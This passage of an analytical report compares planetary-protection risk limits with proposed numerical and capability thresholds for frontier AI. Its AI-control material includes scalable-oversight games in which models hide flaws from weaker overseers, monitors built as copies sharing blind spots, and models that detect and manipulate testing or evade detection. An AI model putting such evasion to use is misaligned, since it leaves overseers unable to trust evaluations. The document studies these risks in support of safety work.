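| International Atomic Energy Agency | A reactor core is damaged | 1 in 10,000 for existing plants; 1 in 100,000 for future ones | Year, for each reactor |
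| International Atomic Energy Agency | A reactor releases a large amount of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 for existing plants; 1 in a million for future ones | Year, for each reactor |
| European rules for Mars samples | A mission releases an unsterilised particle | 1 in a million | 100 years |

An annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over a 70-year life, so the HSE's figure for one person is about 70 times looser than the FDA's lifetime figure. Total risk also grows with the number of sources. If 400 reactors each had a one-in-a-million chance of a large release per year, the chance of at least one release somewhere would be about 1 in 2,500 per year. The Mars limit applies to each mission, so ten missions could together have a risk of one in 100,000.

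Aviation has a limit that looks stricter and has a clearer origin. European regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with a tenth of those accidents caused by the aircraft's own systems. They asked new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allowed each a chance of one in a billion per flight hour. The overall limit comes from recorded accidents, and the Mars limit has no such record behind it.

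### How the stakes change an acceptable probability

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. The table shows how expected loss grows with the number of people affected when the probability stays at one in a million, and how low the probability must be to keep the expected loss the same as for one person.

| Deaths if the event happens | Expected deaths at 1 in a million | Probability with the same expected loss as one person at 1 in a million |
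|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in a trillion |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1 in 8 quadrillion |

The HSE also demands a smaller probability when more people could die, though it does not follow this scale exactly. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, it aims for one in ten million, which is ten times the table's figure for 100 deaths.

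A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone gives each person the same risk as a workplace at the HSE's figure, but the consequences for humanity as a whole are different. If all eight billion people faced separate workplace risks of that size, about 8,000 would die in a year, and regulators could learn from the deaths and tighten the rules. With a single catastrophe of the same probability, most likely nobody would die, but if it happened, no one would be left to learn from it. It would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss that the figure of 8,000 doesn't include. Workers are also paid for jobs that carry some risk, while most people would have no say in whether a mission brought Martian soil to Earth.

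Even a generous allowance for expected deaths puts a strict limit on the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Ord and colleagues used an allowance of 1,000 expected deaths as an illustration for the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no good argument for a value that low.

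Taken to its end, this reasoning would forbid anything with even a far-fetched route to catastrophe, because nobody could show that a risk is below a limit like one in 8 quadrillion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, and answers that it does not apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster there are far from tiny. That answer does not cover Mars samples, for which most experts think the probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel. But a Mars sample has a possible way to do harm, so its risk does not cancel in this way, and someone still has to weigh it against what the mission would teach us.

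The release limit avoids part of this difficulty because a release is only the first step towards harm. Even a one-in-a-million chance of release would meet the strictest figure in the table if the chance that a release killed everyone were below about one in 8 billion. Nobody can demonstrate that number either, but people can work on limiting the harm after a release. The European Science Foundation's group recommended preparing for one with worked-out scenarios, monitoring and local response plans. Halving the expected harm from a release reduces the expected loss as much as halving the probability of release, and emergency teams can rehearse at least part of the response. But the group warned that an organism might spread a long way before anyone noticed if its effects were slow and looked ordinary.

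## Numerical risk thresholds proposed for AI

Few people have put a number on the risk they would accept from AI, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done so for human extinction. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), a press article, quotes him as reasoning that if people accept a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A Shortform (2025) summary of a podcast interview with him gives the limit as less than one in 100 million per year.

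Companies and regulators have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds like these. A capability threshold is defined by what an AI system can do.

### From reactors to extinction

Russell bases his extinction limit on a figure for a meltdown that is a thousand times stricter than the International Atomic Energy Agency's target for core damage at existing plants, which is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. He sets the extinction limit 10 to 100 times stricter than the meltdown figure. Applying the same step to the agency's target would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. The size of the step is also a judgement, since extinction would kill far more than a hundred times as many people as a meltdown.

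Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a current risk of about one in a thousand per year. The same article reports industry leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, 20 percent from Elon Musk and 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai. These estimates have no stated time period, and catastrophic harm need not mean extinction. Spread over a century, 10 percent is about one in a thousand per year, which matches the risk implied by Russell's conclusion. Spread over a decade, it is about one in a hundred per year, which would put AI one million to ten million times over his limit.

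Russell also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would mean a set of limits, with the strictest for extinction.

### The Compton constant

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends with people losing control of it. The constant is an estimate of risk, and they set no maximum acceptable value for it. They want AI to have quantitative safety standards like those for American aircraft and nuclear reactors, and as a first step they measured how often one method of control fails.

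The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, when some scientists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million. The calculated chance then came out slightly lower. Some later accounts change the figure to one in three million, which is a ninth as large. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. The physicists who did the analysis also allowed for a "distant probability" that the reaction was more complicated than they had assumed, so they did not regard their argument as complete.

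Engels and colleagues tested a method in which a weaker, trusted AI supervises a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another, for example by hiding a flaw in a computer program. They rated the players with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how well supervision would work if done in stages, with each model, once trusted, supervising the next stronger one.

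Adding stages of supervision raises the chance of success at each stage, but every stage has to succeed. In a hypothetical example, an overseer has an even chance against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. If a model halfway between them serves as an extra stage, the chance of success is 76 percent at each stage and 58 percent for both. With four stages, it is 85 percent at each but only 52 percent overall. In the paper's own games, the calculated success rates at a gap of 400 points were 51.7 percent for a debate before a judge and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three. Supervision therefore failed about half the time at best, while the paper cites an American limit on reactor core damage of one in 10,000 per year.

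These rates don't measure the Compton constant. The players were models from early 2025 or earlier, and Engels and colleagues point out that acting out an escape in a game is very different from escaping. Multiplying the rates across stages also assumes that the stages fail independently, but every later stage depends on the first trusted model, which could be secretly untrustworthy.

### A 2024 proposal that left the numbers blank

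Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argued in detail for limits on probability but did not propose a figure. In their example, the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They thought regulators should ultimately choose the values, because doing so involves weighing lives, benefits and costs.

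Their survey of other industries shows that existing limits give little guidance. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, much as the Europa task group took its number from COSPAR. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, limits on the yearly probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

The figure also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged but let an operator with little toxic risk accept more risk from debris. The length of time covered matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month limit would suit a company's business year but miss the risk from a biological weapon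 that takes several years to develop.

They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, because companies can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate harm. Suppose a developer accepts a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model enables a deadly biological attack (all the figures here are invented). It estimates a one-in-ten chance that a group tries to use the model this way and a one-in-a-hundred chance that its safeguards fail to stop them. The group's chance of success with the model's help can then be at most one in ten:

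1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The developer would set its capability threshold at the test score where experts expect a group to succeed one time in ten. If it later learned that such attempts were almost certain, the acceptable chance of success would fall to one in a hundred, and the threshold would be too high. Anyone who saw only the score could not tell that it depended on the number of attackers.

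A month before the paper appeared, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and they have mostly used capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this is because researchers studying the risk from weapons of mass destruction mainly run "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model's help. They presumably rely on these studies because nobody has reliable estimates for rare and severe events.

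### The European code and developers' own rules

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models agree to:

- estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate";
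- define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that it has not reached;
- add a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements and safeguards that people get around;
- proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

Developers may add probabilities to their tiers, but the code doesn't require it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. They can still revise their frameworks between releases if they record what changed.

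The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July describes its thresholds in words. One applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models above this threshold, the policy recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" that its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold for automated research does contain numbers, but they measure ability. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation.

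OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the European code and a Californian law, sorts models into tiers by what they can do. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. OpenAI says it estimates both severity and probability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. Readers therefore can't tell whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths would be acceptable, or even a one-in-a-billion chance.

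Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a "Critical" capability, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of zero on whether it states acceptable risk as a quantified severity and probability.

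A capability threshold can still trigger action without a probability estimate. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyber capabilities, whereas earlier models had reached only the High level. The company did not have to show that the model was dangerous before treating it as dangerous. In 1967 Sagan and his co-authors had likewise wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who would relax the rules.

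### A model of cyberattacks, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further than most by estimating harm in dollars. Several of them work for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and they describe the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Their probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) has six steps:

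| Step | Where the inputs come from |
|---|---|
| Choose nine kinds of attack | Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods, refined with four security experts |
| Split each into number of attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage | MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the stages of an attack |
| Estimate each factor without AI | Crime statistics, case studies and security firms' data, with one expert checking each model |
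| Choose tests of AI ability | Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws |
| Estimate how AI with a given test score changes each factor | Nine experts for one kind of attack, and language models playing experts for the others |
| Combine the estimates | Computer simulation that draws values at random from each expert's ranges |

The nine experts gave estimates about ransomware attacks against small companies, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The following invented figures show how the model combines such estimates. An attack has five stages, and all of them must succeed.

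| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 24 |
| Attacks per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that all five stages succeed | 0.55⁵ = 5.0% | 0.60⁵ = 7.8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $168 million |

AI more than triples the expected damage here, although no single factor rises by much more than half. Similarly, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase and none was the main cause across the nine models.

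The range matters as much as the total. If each of the four factors in the estimate with AI could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The total is then uncertain by a factor of about nine, and ranges from $19 million to $1.5 billion. If the errors all go in the same direction, as when an expert overestimates every factor, the range widens to between $2 million and $14 billion.

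In the real study, seven of the nine models estimated a higher risk with the AI of the time than without AI. The estimated risk was significantly higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both tests. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the test task was harder. The simulated experts often predicted a smaller effect than the human experts did, and were more certain of it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

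### What planetary protection has in common with AI

Writers on AI thresholds usually compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, and the proposals above do not seem to draw on planetary protection. The parallels with planetary protection are therefore this report's own inferences, though the facts about AI behind them come from these sources.

Capability tests resemble spore counts because both measure something that people can check but whose link to harm is uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as a proxy for risk that often neglects outside factors, such as who might attack. Spore counts and capability tests also both have gaps. The spore assay can't detect microbes that need cold or cannot tolerate oxygen. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of how well AI deceives people into giving up passwords,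 so they had to infer that ability from scores on hacking tasks.

Estimates of catastrophe are more like the probability of growth (Pg), which no experiment on Mars has measured. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tests its risk score on simulated failures, because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. Boeing's researchers similarly sandblasted pellets to learn how microbes might escape on Mars. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributes this to immature testing methods and does not conclude that the risk is low. Viking's scientists faced the same problem at the Martian poles, where neither lander had looked for water.

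Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 90 percent of language models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while human experts did not converge. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text and may be repeating the same widely read guess.

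Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, much as all the organisms on a lander face the same conditions on Mars, so their outcomes are not independent. Ignoring this dependence usually overstated the contamination risk for Mars, but it can understate the risk from AI because developers often use AI to monitor AI. Three monitors that are copies of one model with the same blind spot may catch little more than one monitor would.

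A limit on total risk would have to be divided among developers, as COSPAR's limit for Mars had to be divided among countries. Anthropic writes that the overall risk depends on many developers. The European code's chairs expected its safety chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If ten companies shared Russell's looser limit equally and each released four models a year, each model would be allowed at most a one-in-four-billion chance of causing extinction. Nobody has the authority to assign these shares worldwide, just as NASA had no authority over Soviet launches.

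Without a limit on total risk, risk can accumulate unnoticed. Many developers assess how much risk a model adds to what is already available, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this baseline keeps moving. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 even though each one passes the test. COSPAR's spore limits for Mars landers have a similar gap.

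### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike contamination of Mars, many lesser harms from AI have a record. Police and security firms count ransomware attacks, so part of Murray and colleagues' model is based on observed frequencies. Even with data, analysts must decide how to estimate the probability of a harm that has not yet occurred. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that one statistician may give such a harm a probability of zero, while another starts from a prior belief and gets a higher figure.

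Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations and none has led a user to self-harm. The observed frequency is zero. Someone who initially considered every possible rate equally likely would now estimate one in a million, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a million. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, these figures imply zero, 100 or up to 300 cases daily. The company could check within a day or so which was closest, if it could find out what happened to its users, but nobody can do this for extinction or for the contamination of Mars.

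An estimate of AI risk may also be out of date before reviewers have finished checking it, because AI systems change far faster than planets do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, solved about 20 percent of the Cybench tasks, while Claude 4.5, from that September, solved about 60 percent. A single model can also become more capable after its release as people build better tools around it, so OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on its models' capabilities. A spacecraft's spore count before launch, by contrast, is close to an upper bound, since few spores will multiply on the way.

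Unlike the spores counted in planetary protection, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic says it can't guarantee meeting its standard for misaligned AI, partly because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes models that reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. Low scores from such a model would be poor evidence of safety, and running more tests of the same kind would not help much.

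Competition also matters more for AI than for planetary protection. Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. *Planetary Contamination II* similarly cited Soviet missions to justify looser American rules. But an American delay would not have made Soviet probes dirtier, whereas an AI developer that drops out may lose its influence over how others build AI. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects its rivals to.

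Engineers understand sealed containers better than anyone understands the barriers around an AI system. They can drop a sample capsule, measure the damage and predict fairly well what the next impact will do. People trying to get past an AI company's filters study them and change their methods. If someone steals a model or its developer publishes it, others can copy it without limit. Murray and colleagues therefore assume that attackers have full use of whatever dangerous abilities a model has. A developer that estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance of its safeguards failing would have little basis for expecting that estimate to hold a year later.

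### Whether to use a number at all

People who favour numbers argue that numerical estimates expose assumptions. Murray and colleagues hope that specific estimates will let experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult if one says "moderate" and another says "high". Critics can reply that seeing a disagreement does not settle it. Planetary scientists argued openly about Pg for years without agreeing on a value, but the argument showed them what to study, such as whether Mars had usable water.

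Numerical risk estimates also let companies compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies could set the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and from biological weapons, and then spend their safety budgets where they save the most lives. Capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one field than in another without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, but a limit adds a commitment to act on them.

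Numerical risk estimates can look more precise than they are. Murray and colleagues warn against using their own, and the range in the ransomware example above covers a factor of about 80 even on favourable assumptions. But replacing a wide range with the word "high" does not reduce the uncertainty, and the range at least shows which decisions the estimate can support. If a regulator's limit were $10 billion of damage per year, the range of $19 million to $1.5 billion would fall entirely below it. If the limit were $100 million, it would fall inside the range, and the regulator could not use the estimate to decide whether the risk was acceptable. This reasoning holds only if the range reflects the full uncertainty. If the errors in the four factors all ran the same way, the upper end would be $14 billion, which exceeds even the $10 billion limit.

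A more serious objection is that companies will adjust their estimates until they meet the threshold. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds create this incentive. Fixing the limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it increases the pressure to estimate a low one. In planetary protection, changes to the calculations brought Juno and Europa Clipper under the limit for Europa, which at least invites suspicion. Such adjustments are hard to police because, as in these cases, they can have scientific reasons.

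A company can also stay below a capability threshold by choosing easier tests or making less effort to draw out what its model can do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' risk estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a scenario among several assessors, so that none of them can tell whether the final estimate is below the threshold. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate the chances of planning it, obtaining the organism, growing it, preparing it and releasing it.

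That would make it harder to aim for a particular total, but the assessors could underestimate the risk by overlooking that a group that has completed four stages is probably unusually skilled. If all five assessors say one in ten, the product is one in 100,000. If such a group's chance at the fifth stage is actually one in two, the total is one in 20,000. Each assessor would therefore have to estimate the chance for a group that had already completed the earlier stages, without knowing the others' answers.
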